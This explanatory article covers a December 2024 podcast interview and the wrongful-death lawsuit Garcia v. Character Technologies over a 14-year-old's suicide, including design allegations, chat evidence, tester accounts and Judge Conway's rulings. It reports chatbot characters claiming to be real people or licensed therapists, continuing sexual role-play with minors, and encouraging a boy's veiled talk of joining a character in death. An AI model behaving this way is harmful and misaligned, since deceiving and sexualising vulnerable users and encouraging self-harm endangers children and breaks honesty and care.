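# Megan Garcia and Meetali Jain on suing Character.AI and Google: the On with Kara Swisher interview of December 2024

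## What was the interview, and who took part?

*Did a Chatbot Cause Her Son's Death? Megan Garcia v. Character.AI & Google* (2024) is an episode of the podcast On with Kara Swisher, released on 5 December 2024 and about 73 minutes long. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, interviews Megan Garcia and Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. About six weeks before the episode, Garcia had brought a wrongful-death suit (a civil claim that someone's fault caused a death) against the company that ran the service, its two founders and Google. According to the published description, the three discuss the allegations in that suit. Written statements from both companies appear with the description.

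Swisher had covered the technology industry for decades by then. In *Live with Kara Swisher*, Marc Airhart (2024) introduced her to a university audience as the author of *Burn Book* and the host of On, which New York magazine distributes along with her other podcast, Pivot.

Garcia is herself a lawyer with her own practice, and she founded the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which raises awareness of the dangers of AI chatbots, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she described herself as "a wife, a lawyer, and above all, a mother to three precious boys."

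Jain founded and directs Tech Justice Law, known at the time of the episode as the Tech Justice Law Project. It brings lawsuits over harm from AI chatbots, chosen partly for their effect on the law. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), Jain estimated that around 250 people had contacted the organisation about such harm since Garcia first did. Tech Justice Law shared the Garcia case with the Social Media Victims Law Center.

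### What Character.AI was

Character.AI was an app and also the common name for the company that made it, Character Technologies. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to found the company in November 2021. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word. De Freitas had wanted a computer he could talk to since his childhood in Brazil, according to Jesse Barron's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), the fullest reported account of the case. The pair had worked on Google's chatbot Meena, which Google held back over safety concerns. They released Character.AI to the public in September 2022. By March 2023, Andreessen Horowitz had invested $150 million in the company at a valuation of $1 billion.

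Character.AI called the personas that users could talk to "characters". Some were ready-made, and users could create others by entering a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and an opening greeting, then adding a picture and choosing a voice. Another box, the "definition", usually held some sample dialogue. Garcia's lawyers set out these steps in the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which opened the suit. In a conversation, the character's greeting was the most that its maker could have written. The company's language model generated everything the character said after that, and the maker could never read other people's conversations with it.

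Character.AI was a companion chatbot, meaning one built to act as a friend, partner or fictional person in continuing conversation. People mostly use an assistant such as ChatGPT for tasks, such as getting a summary or a recipe, while Character.AI was built for the conversation itself. A character would typically open by setting a scene and then stay in its role through an open-ended chat. *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, by Sherry Turkle and Pat Pataranutaporn, lists the roles such products play as "confidants, lovers, psychotherapists and mentors". The distinction is blurry in practice, and some of the ChatGPT users who later came to Jain had begun by asking for help with holiday recommendations and dinner plans.

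Character.AI had a large audience, much of it young. Turkle and Pataranutaporn put it at more than 20 million people, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz boasted in 2023 that users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. In September 2024 the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff that slower growth was partly due to the back-to-school season, according to messages seen by The Information. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until about July 2024. It was free, with a paid tier at $9.99 a month. Small type at the bottom of the screen reminded users that everything characters say is made up.

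### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer lived in Orlando, half the time with his father and half with his mother, stepfather and two small half-brothers. His parents were stricter about devices than most. They didn't give him a phone until just before his twelfth birthday, and they kept the passcode, limited his screen time and lectured him about bullying, pornography and sexting. His parents had not heard of Character.AI when he downloaded it in April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14.

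He tried various characters at first, including a teacher and a therapist. By the summer he had settled on one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, and was chatting with it almost daily. He wrote as her brother and lover, and much of the talk was sexual. The general character of these chats is clear because Barron read them and quotes from them.

The changes at home and at school are also fairly well documented. Setzer gave up basketball, although he was already six foot three and his father had played at a high level in college. At the end of August he got his first demerit, for falling asleep in class the day after a long session on the app. He got two more in September and seven in October. On a family trip to the beach he would not leave the hotel room. When his parents took his phone away, the complaint alleges, he looked for old devices to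 use instead, and he once borrowed his mother's computer for homework and used it to open a new Character.AI account. He paid for the premium tier with a debit card meant for the school vending machines.

His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The therapist did not know about the app either. Barron adds that the family had wondered whether Setzer's high-functioning Asperger's was causing the trouble. Garcia suspected bullying or a girl.

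That winter he told the Daenerys character that he thought about killing himself. When he used words such as "suicide", Barron found, the replies tried to dissuade him, and a therapist character had earlier urged him to talk to his family or call a hotline. But when he wrote more obliquely about joining Daenerys in her world, the replies encouraged him. Both sides in the lawsuit could therefore cite the chats. Character.AI's lawyers argued that the bot had explicitly discouraged suicide, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, while the complaint focuses on a conversation in which the character kept returning to the subject.

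On 23 February 2024, after Setzer talked back to a teacher, his parents took his phone and told him he would not get it back until the school year ended in May. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany". Five days later he found the phone and exchanged a few last messages with the character on Character.AI before he died that evening.

Garcia learned of the app the next day, when a detective called to say it was the last thing open on her son's phone. She spent the next two months going through his digital life. His Apple account was linked to hers, so she could reset the password and get into his Character.AI profile, where she recovered some of the conversations. She also found the journal in his bedroom. She then emailed Jain on a Friday afternoon.

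Jain rang back and, she later said, knew within minutes that this was "the case that we had been expecting for a long time". She said in the Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024) that public debate about AI harm had been mostly hypothetical, and that her organisation was waiting for a concrete case, probably one involving a child. So the lawyers seem to have seen this as a test case from the first phone call. They filed it in the federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes it as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

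The chats, the journal, the school record and the police report exist, and people other than Garcia's lawyers have seen at least some of them. But the record has gaps. Users could edit a character's replies, and some of the recovered messages are labeled "edited", so the surviving text may differ from what the model first produced. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had reviewed further statements her son made in his last minutes, but that she had not been allowed to see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

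The claim that the app caused his decline and death is an allegation. A month before the Swisher interview, Jain acknowledged that "there may have been other factors at play in his real life". In its *Order* of May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida retold the story much as the complaint does, but only because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In such a motion, a defendant asks the court to end a case early because the allegations would not be enough to win even if true. The parties later settled, and no jury weighed the evidence.

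The complaint alleges that Setzer lacked the maturity to understand that the Daenerys character was not real. But in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, a New York Times column published the day after the filing, Kevin Roose (2024) reported that Setzer knew "Dany" was not a real person and that the replies came from a language model. Setzer's journal complicates both accounts, because in it he wrote of detaching from "reality", which he put in quotation marks himself, and of Daenerys waiting for him on the other side. A 14-year-old could perhaps know how the chatbot worked and still believe she was there.

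### What the companies told Swisher's programme

Character.AI declined to comment on pending litigation, but said it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and offered the family condolences. Most of its statement was about safety features. The company said its trust and safety team had added several over the previous seven months, including a pop-up that directs users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline when they type terms related to self-harm or suicide. It said it was also improving how it detects and intervenes in messages that break its rules, and adding a notification about time spent on the app. It promised under-18s "a fundamentally different experience", with less chance of seeing sensitive or suggestive content, "while preserving their ability to use the platform".

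Seven months before December 2024 was about May, some two months after Setzer died. That fits with Jain's statement in November that her team had found no such pop-up in any of the conversations they could read. The promise to keep teenagers on the platform also ruled out one thing she wanted, a moratorium on such chatbots for anyone under 18.

Google replied through a spokesperson, Jose Castaneda, who expressed sympathy and said that Google and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies". He said Google had "never had a role in designing or managing their AI model or technologies" and had not used them in its own products. He added that Google had taken a cautious approach to releasing AI, with rigorous testing. He did not mention that Google had rehired both of Character.AI's founders four months earlier, in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a licence to Character.AI's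 technology.

### The other interviews

Garcia and Jain had told the story several times before they spoke to Swisher. In the week of the filing, Garcia talked to CNN, and Roose played part of an interview with her on the podcast Hard Fork, as Fortune reported. On 24 October, the podcast Your Undivided Attention released *When the "Person" Abusing Your Child is a Chatbot* (2024), a long conversation between Garcia and the journalist Laurie Segall.

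Jain appeared on the same podcast on 7 November, and the transcript of that episode is the best guide to how she was framing the case a month before she met Swisher. The episode was sympathetic to her case. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, makes the podcast. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, joined Jain and spoke of "our testing" of the app, and the host, Tristan Harris, ended by asking listeners to spread word of the case.

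Both women then spoke to Taylor Owen for Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son's Death?* (2025), released on 14 January. Character.AI again supplied a statement, which was longer and more technical than the December one and offered no condolences. It said the separate experience for teenagers that it had been "creating" in December had now launched as a separate model, with stricter filters on its replies and a narrower set of characters to search. Parental controls would follow. The company also said there was "no ongoing relationship" with Google, only a one-time licence and Shazeer's return to his old employer. Google did not respond in time for publication.

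Swisher returned to the subject in September 2025, when she interviewed the parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who had died by suicide. They were suing OpenAI over its assistant, ChatGPT. Garcia has also kept giving interviews. In February 2026 the Financial Times journalist Cristina Criddle spoke to her for *Artificial intimacy* (2026), and in the same episode questioned Karandeep Anand, by then Character.AI's chief executive.

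## What did Garcia and Jain say was wrong with the chatbot's design?

Garcia and Jain blamed Character.AI's overall design more than any one conversation. "The deception is by design," Jain said in the Tech Justice Law Project's press release on the filing. The legal team filed the complaint in October 2024 and amended it that November. The judge had asked for details of Google's citizenship to check that a federal court could hear the case, according to Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son’s Suicide* (2024). The amended complaint appears to have kept the main design allegations, based on a later summary by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida.

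### Human-like design

Human-like design means features that make a chatbot seem like a person with feelings. Character.AI's chat window looked like an ordinary messaging app, including the three dots that usually mean someone is typing. Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and mentioned having lives offline. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Camille Carlton gave the example of a character that apologised for replying slowly, saying it had been having dinner. When users asked, many characters insisted that they were real people.

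The company also added voices, first for subscribers in about November 2023 and then for everyone by March 2024. Garcia's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project believe Setzer used them, but they infer this from emails about the feature that he received in January. Two-way voice calls arrived in June 2024, after his death. Characters could also imitate real people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) recounts that some months after Setzer died, Garcia called Jain to say that there were now chatbots of him on Character.AI.

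The harm alleged here is attachment. People have responded to chatbots in this way since the 1960s, when a simple program called ELIZA convinced many of its users that it was a human psychotherapist. Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, knew about this tendency. While at Google, they co-wrote a paper on LaMDA, the language model they worked on there, warning that people bring social expectations to human-like agents even when they know the agents aren't human. This warning is probably the best support for this part of Garcia's case, because it means the case doesn't depend on whether her son mistook the character for a person. He wrote in his journal as though the Daenerys character had feelings, saying that when they were apart, both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy".

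Character.AI's answer was the disclaimer above every chat. In October 2024 it told Roose that it would add a blunter one beginning "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person." But the LaMDA paper suggests that a clearer label would do little about attachment, and characters were already contradicting the existing one. Garcia's lawyers wanted the company to change the replies themselves. They proposed stopping characters from saying "I", showing typing dots, using filler words, speaking in human voices or telling personal anecdotes. Removing "I" would ruin most role-play, but the company could remove the typing dots and the claims to be human with little loss to anyone.

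### Agreement and memory

Developers train language models to be helpful and polite, and as a result the models tend to go along with users, a trait known as sycophancy. Garcia's lawyers tried to show this in June 2024. They made a character called Maggie Lawson and instructed it never to tell stories. When their tester asked for a story about Montana, it told one immediately. They instructed another character never to swear, and it supplied a list of swear words on request. In a fresh chat the same character hesitated first, then gave a few anyway. At least in these tests, the model followed the user's requests over the character creator's instructions.

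That finding is narrower than Garcia's complaint to the Senate that the chatbots constantly mirrored and validated children's emotions. Her son's chats only partly support her complaint. In one exchange that Roose printed, the Daenerys character reacted angrily to his mention of suicide and said it would not let him hurt himself. In another, which the court quoted, he promised to keep living, and the character then asked him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women, demands that a merely agreeable companion would not make. The character does seem to have consistently accepted the fantasy, including his view that the real world was cruel and that he was meaningless in it. None of the changes that Character.AI described to Roose or Swisher dealt with this.

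The company advertised chatbots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you". A language model writes each reply from the text it receives, which normally includes earlier parts of the conversation, so a character can mention things a user has confided. Users could also write a "persona", a description of themselves that influenced the replies, and Setzer had several. Garcia told the Senate that the memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids", while her lawyers had alleged only that the Daenerys character seemed to remember him. Neither statement establishes how much the system retained, and the complaint about memory is the weakest of the design complaints. Still, Setzer kept talking to characters for ten months, and he would probably have lost interest sooner if they hadn't remembered him from one day to the next.

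### Sexual role-play with minors

Garcia's lawyers allege that Setzer mentioned his age in some chats and that the sexual content continued anyway. They blame the training data. Text from the internet contains a lot of sexual material, and a model can follow the patterns in it more closely than a user's instructions. Their tester, using an account that listed an age of 13, made a character based on Beth Dutton from the TV series *Yellowstone* and instructed it never to kiss anyone. The character kissed the tester after a few exchanges.

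A second test, in August 2024, provides stronger evidence. The tester opened an account as someone who had turned 13 that day and spent just under an hour with characters the app recommended. In one conversation, which became sexual, the tester wrote 80 words and the model wrote 4,135, so it is hard to argue that the tester wrote most of the scene. A pop-up appeared eight times saying that a reply had broken the guidelines, but the conversation continued. The company could evidently detect some of this material, but its filter removed individual replies without changing the character. All these tests came from the plaintiff's side, and together they lasted about two hours.

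The company had a partial answer in Setzer's case. It reviewed his account and told Roose that someone, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the more graphic replies, but Roose found that most of the messages Setzer received were unedited. Garcia's lawyers raised a potentially more awkward point in a September 2025 filing, attached to Garcia's Senate testimony. They wrote that Setzer had created characters that produced sexually explicit exchanges and messages encouraging self-harm. This gives him a larger part in creating the material than the original complaint suggested, but it doesn't help the company much, since he was a child and its model wrote the replies. The lawyers argued that sexual role-play harms a minor whichever side starts it.

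Character.AI seems to have tightened its filters around July 2024, judging by a run of one-star reviews from users who missed the old settings. The separate model for teenagers followed that winter.

### Characters posing as therapists

Setzer talked to at least two characters that offered emotional support, "Therapist" and "Are You Feeling Lonely". One character he used described itself as a licensed therapist in cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and its page showed 27.4 million chats by the end of August 2024. The app recommended a character called Mental Health Helper to an account registered to a 13-year-old. When the August tester asked that character whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. Jain told the Center for Humane Technology that her own team sometimes wondered, while testing such characters, whether a human had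 taken over.

A human therapist can recognise that a child is in danger and tell someone. Garcia's lawyers point to the lack of this protection as a harm, which is plausible, but they had not seen everything Setzer said to these characters. In the exchange Barron described, the therapist character gave sensible advice. The problem may have been more that Setzer used chatbots in place of a human therapist. According to Roose, he had a real therapist but preferred to discuss his problems with "Dany".

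The company relied on its general disclaimer here as well. Shazeer knew by August 2023 that people used the product in this way. He said on a podcast that month that users spoke of a video game character "who is now my new therapist".

### Age rating and marketing

An app's age rating matters mainly because parental controls use it. When Character.AI's rating rose from 12+ to 17+ in the summer of 2024, under-17s complained in App Store reviews that they could no longer use the app. Setzer's parents restricted his phone, so a higher rating might have blocked the app or at least alerted them to it. Garcia's lawyers allege that the company misdescribed its product to get the lower rating. They make that claim "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

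The company's terms required users to be at least 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe, so the rating covered children whom the terms excluded. Setzer, at 14, met both the rating and the American age limit. The wider objection is that the product was unsuitable for any teenager. Garcia's lawyers cite research showing that the parts of the brain governing impulse control are among the last to mature, and Garcia told the ABA Journal that the app had "an addictive nature".

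There is some evidence that the company knew how young its audience was. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, would not tell Roose how many users were under 18, but he said that "Gen Z and younger millennials" made up a significant part of the app's users. One of the most popular characters was called "High School Simulator". In October 2024 the app still had no parental controls. Jain agreed with Tristan Harris that Google's app store had made the app an editor's pick for children. Garcia told the Senate that Shazeer had said the product was meant to "replace your mom", but he may well have been joking, and the remark is little evidence of marketing to children.

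Jain thought the rating change might have been a clean-up connected with the Google deal, but called this conjecture. In October 2025, Character.AI announced a much larger change: it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s. The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a later complaint that they could still use other features.

### Talk of self-harm

At the time of Setzer's death, the app had no active pop-up to direct him to a suicide hotline, so any response to his suicidal messages depended on what the model wrote in character. Garcia's lawyers quote a conversation in which the Daenerys character asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubts, told him they were no reason to hold back. A counsellor might also ask about a plan, but to get the person help. In another conversation, from 2023, he repeatedly said he wanted to die, and the replies did not address this and became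 sexual.

The lawyers say the character kept returning to suicide because the company had programmed it to take the initiative, as a person would. A simpler explanation may be that a model continuing a dramatic scene tends to pick up the scene's most dramatic element. Either way, nothing in the system stopped the scene.

By October 2024 Character.AI was showing a hotline message to some users who typed certain keywords, and Ruoti promised to expand the list for minors. Roose had already discussed depression and self-harm on his own account without triggering a pop-up. Keywords would have caught Setzer's direct statements but probably missed his talk of joining Daenerys in her world, which the chatbot also encouraged. Similarly, when the tester in June 2024 wrote of not wanting to be here any more, the character called the idea dangerous and then invited the tester into its reality.

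### Training on children's chats

Character.AI trained its own model, used it to run the characters, and trained it further on what users wrote. Garcia's lawyers objected that the company was taking a child's most private thoughts without valid consent, and that a model that learns from sexual chats with minors will produce more of them. Only the second problem could have contributed to Setzer's death, and it is hard to prove. Jain said "We don't know" when Harris asked what data the sexual replies came from.

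The lawyers also argued that the data must have been the real aim, because the subscriptions made no financial sense. The service cost about $30 million a month to run and took in roughly $1.4 million from some 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 each. But start-ups often lose money on that scale while investors pay for growth, and Google may simply have wanted Shazeer back.

Google told Roose that its licence covered the underlying models, not the chatbots or user data. This only partly answers the objection, because the models had learned from users. Jain raised the possibility of disgorgement, a remedy that makes a company give up what it wrongfully gained. She was unsure what that would mean in practice, and suggested options ranging from retraining the model to destroying it. By the time of the filing, Character.AI had largely stopped building its own models and was adapting open-source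 ones such as Meta's Llama.

### Did the chatbot cause his death?

The records partly settle whether a chatbot caused Setzer's death, the question in the episode's title, and they suggest that the app was more than incidental to his last months. Setzer messaged the Daenerys character dozens of times a day and wrote that he could not go a single day without it. After his parents took his phone in February 2024, he tried to get back to the app on his mother's Kindle and then on her work computer. He told the character that he was thinking about suicide, and some of the replies encouraged him.

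The journal is more ambiguous about how the chatbot affected him. He listed "my life, sex, not being lonely" and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. He liked staying in his room because he felt more at peace there and "just happier". He may have been finding relief from a misery that had other causes or withdrawing from everything else, and quite possibly both.

The timing supports Garcia's account. Her lawyers say her son began withdrawing from family life in May or June 2023, a month or two after he downloaded the app, and began having trouble at school in August. She told Roose that he had never had serious behavioural or mental health problems before. Lost sleep is perhaps the most convincing link between the app and his decline. The school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up. But a chatbot can cause that kind of harm without giving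 a single bad reply, and a video game could have had the same effect.

Other things were happening in Setzer's life too. He started ninth grade in August 2023, had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, and was in trouble with his teachers. Garcia's lawyers attribute his distress after his parents took his phone to dependency on the app, and his journal entry about "Dany" from that day supports this. But he was also 14 and facing a long punishment, which could itself have upset him. "Adolescent mental health problems rarely stem from a single cause," Roose wrote, and Jain had said much the same about Setzer.

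The chat logs don't show whether the app made him unhappy, unhappiness drove him to the app, or both. They also don't show whether he would have grown less attached to a character without typing dots or a memory. The evidence that Character.AI contributed to his decline is strong, but no chat log could show whether he would have lived without it.

### Evidence from other young users

Tests with child accounts have continued since the lawsuit. Garcia cited two publications from 2025 to the Senate: a report on Character.AI by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, based on accounts registered to children, and a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families. Such tests can show what the product will say to an account with a child's age on it, which is what a company most needs to know to fix it. But adults type the messages, following a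 plan, so the results don't show how many real children have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards.

Reports from families, by contrast, concern real users and real harm, but they come only from people who already blame a chatbot. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that dependency was especially common among boys and men, with little research to explain why. The hundreds of people who have contacted Jain do not show how common harm is, because users who were fine do not come forward.

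Some users say that companion chatbots help them. Roose interviewed several for an earlier column, and his own experience with the chatbots was mostly positive. Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that the technology might be beneficial, though Jain saw very little sign that it benefits children, as opposed to adults. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher who has studied these apps, told Roose that she did not think they were inherently dangerous, but she saw evidence of danger for users who were depressed, chronically lonely or going through change. She added that "teenagers are often going through change".

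Her distinction also shows why it is so hard to establish cause from surveys. If lonely teenagers are the most drawn to companion chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than their classmates even if the chatbots have no effect on them. To learn whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier, researchers would have to measure the same teenagers before they first used such an app and again over the following months, or randomly assign some users to stop.

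## On what legal grounds could Character.AI and Google be liable?

In Garcia v. Character Technologies (No. 6:24-cv-01903, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida), Garcia sued under many legal theories, as plaintiffs often do when the law is unsettled. Tech Policy Press lists strict product liability, negligence, negligence per se, wrongful death and survivorship, loss of filial consortium, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI.

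Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in an order filed on 21 May 2025, letting every claim continue except the one for emotional distress. Jain's organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project, called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). But the judge made no findings of fact at this stage, so the order does not establish that the app was defective or that it harmed anyone. Character.AI made a similar point in a statement that Futurism printed, saying the court "was not ready to rule on all" of its arguments.

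### What Garcia had to prove

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by products with defective designs or inadequate warnings. This liability is strict, so a company can lose even if it took reasonable steps to prevent the harm, as the law lecturer Nick Hafen explains in The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025). For design defect, Garcia had to show that Character.AI was a product, that its design was defective and that the defect caused her son's death. Her lawyers argued that the company could have made the product much safer for minors at little or no extra cost.

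For failure to warn, Garcia had to show that a proper warning would have prevented the death. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff ignored existing warnings or already knew the risk. The defendants said Garcia should have alleged that she habitually read warnings or used parental controls. Conway knew of no authority requiring that, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the dangers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman asks whether a warning would have reached her at all, since her son was the user. That is a fair question, though a higher age rating might have alerted her.

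To prove negligence, which concerns the company's conduct, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed her son a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused his death. Under negligence per se, breaking certain statutes counts as negligence in itself. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for someone the sender knows, or should know, is under 16. It is doubtful that a text chat counts, and Conway let the claim proceed mainly because neither side had argued the point properly.

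The claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act required a deceptive act that caused actual damage. Conway accepted that characters' claims to be real people could be deceptive, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son thought the therapist characters held licences. Garcia did allege that he believed the characters were real, but he reportedly knew that "Dany" was not. Goldman adds that characters' claims to be real are part of the fiction, not marketing. He is probably right about a fantasy queen, but less so about a "therapist" assuring a child that it is human.

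Wrongful death is mainly a way to recover damages, so Garcia had to prove one of the other wrongs and show that it caused her son's death. The survivorship claim covered what her son could have claimed himself, and the claim for loss of filial consortium covered a parent's loss of a child's company.

In her unjust enrichment claim, Garcia wanted the defendants to give up what they had gained from her son's subscription and chats. Conway was not ready to say that access to the app was adequate compensation for the son's data. Goldman objects that nearly every online business keeps user data to improve its service, so this reasoning would make most of them liable.

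The emotional distress claim failed for two reasons. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact before they find conduct outrageous enough to support such a claim, and the conduct here all took place on a screen. It was also directed at Setzer, and his mother was not present for it.

### Liability for a suicide

Because Setzer took his own life, every claim over his death raised the question of causation. Garcia needed to show factual causation, meaning that he would not have died without the defendants' wrongdoing. She also needed to show legal causation, meaning that his death was foreseeable enough for the law to hold them responsible. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to find legal causation in suicide cases because they tend to see suicide as the person's independent act.

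Florida law does not normally give one person a duty to prevent another's suicide. The main exception is for those who take custody of someone, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at Character.AI had physical custody of her son, but argued that the company's control over the app was enough. Judge Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for this, and relied instead on a 1992 decision of the Florida Supreme Court. Under that decision, anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it if they can control it. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew the risks when they released the app, and Conway found that sufficient at this stage.

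On a Hoover Institution podcast two weeks before the order, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer (2025) raised different doubts about foreseeability. Volokh argued that a foreseeable harm is not enough for negligence, because the conduct must also have been unreasonable. For example, a newspaper that reports on someone accused of abusing children can foresee that a reader might attack the accused, but it is not liable just for that. Bambauer was not sure that the company could have foreseen the suicide at all, and thought it might argue that its chatbots helped users more than they harmed them. The argument about overall benefit is weaker, since a medicine can help most patients and still pose a foreseeable danger to a few. She also thought the change in Setzer's behaviour after he began using the app might make a good case for factual causation.

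Garcia's lawyers returned to causation in a September 2025 filing, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. They argued that a jury should decide the question, and that their most significant evidence was a message Setzer sent to a character minutes before he died. The text is redacted in the public copy, but such a message could show how much the character occupied his thoughts. The product claims also required proof that a defect in the app led to his death, so showing that the replies harmed him would not have been enough.

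### Why the suit attacked a product

Garcia's lawyers accepted this extra difficulty because suing over words alone would probably have failed. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They rejected product claims over the video game Mortal Kombat after a stabbing, and over Dungeons & Dragons after a suicide. Her lawyers' response to the motions therefore focused on the decision to build a chatbot that the defendants knew, or should have known, would behave in this way, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

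Character.AI said it provided a service rather than a product. Conway looked for guidance in cases about other apps. In 2022 a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured plaintiff blamed its distracting design for a crash. In a case against the dating app Grindr, a magistrate judge had recommended a similar approach, but the parties ended the case before anyone adopted the recommendation. Although these precedents are thin, Conway held that Character.AI counted as a product where Garcia was complaining about flaws in the app itself, but not where she was complaining about the ideas or words it conveyed.

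The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content as design features. It treated the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide as content. Those messages could support the product claims only indirectly, because Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

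Goldman calls this division "completely nonsensical". In his view, nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and its design is expression. He has a point about the mannerisms, since a character's "Uhm" is both a design feature and a word. But one can describe an age check without mentioning any conversation. Goldman argued that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring age checks online, and that an app therefore cannot be defective for lacking one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages.

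### The First Amendment and Section 230

Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Its motion of January 2025 cited failed lawsuits over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and Dungeons & Dragons. Courthouse News quotes the company's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin: "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims." In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (2025), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert found the motion forceful and saw "a mountain of case-law precedent" behind it. But most of those precedents involve songs, games and films that were the same for everyone, whereas Character.AI's chatbot was replying to one boy who had told it he wanted to die.

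The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Calvert considers this critical because it lets a court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators are speaking. Goldman sees another advantage, since a company that does not call itself the publisher can still deny being one if someone sues it for defamation. But he was uncomfortable with the argument in this case because the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to what he received.

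Section 230 is the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Technology companies often rely on it, but Character.AI does not seem to have done so here. The motion did not explicitly cite it, according to Tech Edt's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*, and Conway's order never mentions it. The company did not necessarily concede that the statute could never apply, but the defence would have been hard to make because the company's own model wrote the characters' replies. Setzer edited some messages, which might have given the company a limited argument about those.

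Garcia's side answered that the First Amendment protects human expression and that a language model has no ideas to convey. A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado supported her in a brief (TLPC, 2025). The clinic argued that model output lacks human intent and that the court needed a factual record before deciding the question.

Volokh and Bambauer thought the human-speaker argument was wrong. Volokh imagined a robot that scans old library books and puts them online. If a reader of *Romeo and Juliet* then died by suicide, the First Amendment would surely block a lawsuit, although Shakespeare is long dead and nobody chose to publish that play. It would do so to protect other readers' right to read the play. This is a strong argument for protecting at least some machine output, but it answers Garcia less completely, because a human wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and the robot only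 copied it.

Both professors accepted that protected speech can sometimes lead to liability. Bambauer said that someone who carelessly tells a driver that no car is coming can lose a negligence case. Volokh could imagine liability in a private conversation if the speaker ignored clear warning signs, and he thought the rules might differ for children. But he doubted that this applied to chatbots, because he thought software cannot reliably tell whether a user is suicidal or playing a part. That is true of ambiguous role-play but less convincing when a user says directly that he wants to die, since Character.AI later began showing a hotline message in response to certain words.

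In her ruling on speech, Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She wrote that the defendants had likened chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar in the ways that had earned those media protection. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI tool.

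So Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, and Character.AI could still win on this point later. The Center for Humane Technology's *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?* is nearly right when it reports that she rejected the free-speech argument "for now", but it omits that she accepted the company's right to assert its users' free-speech rights.

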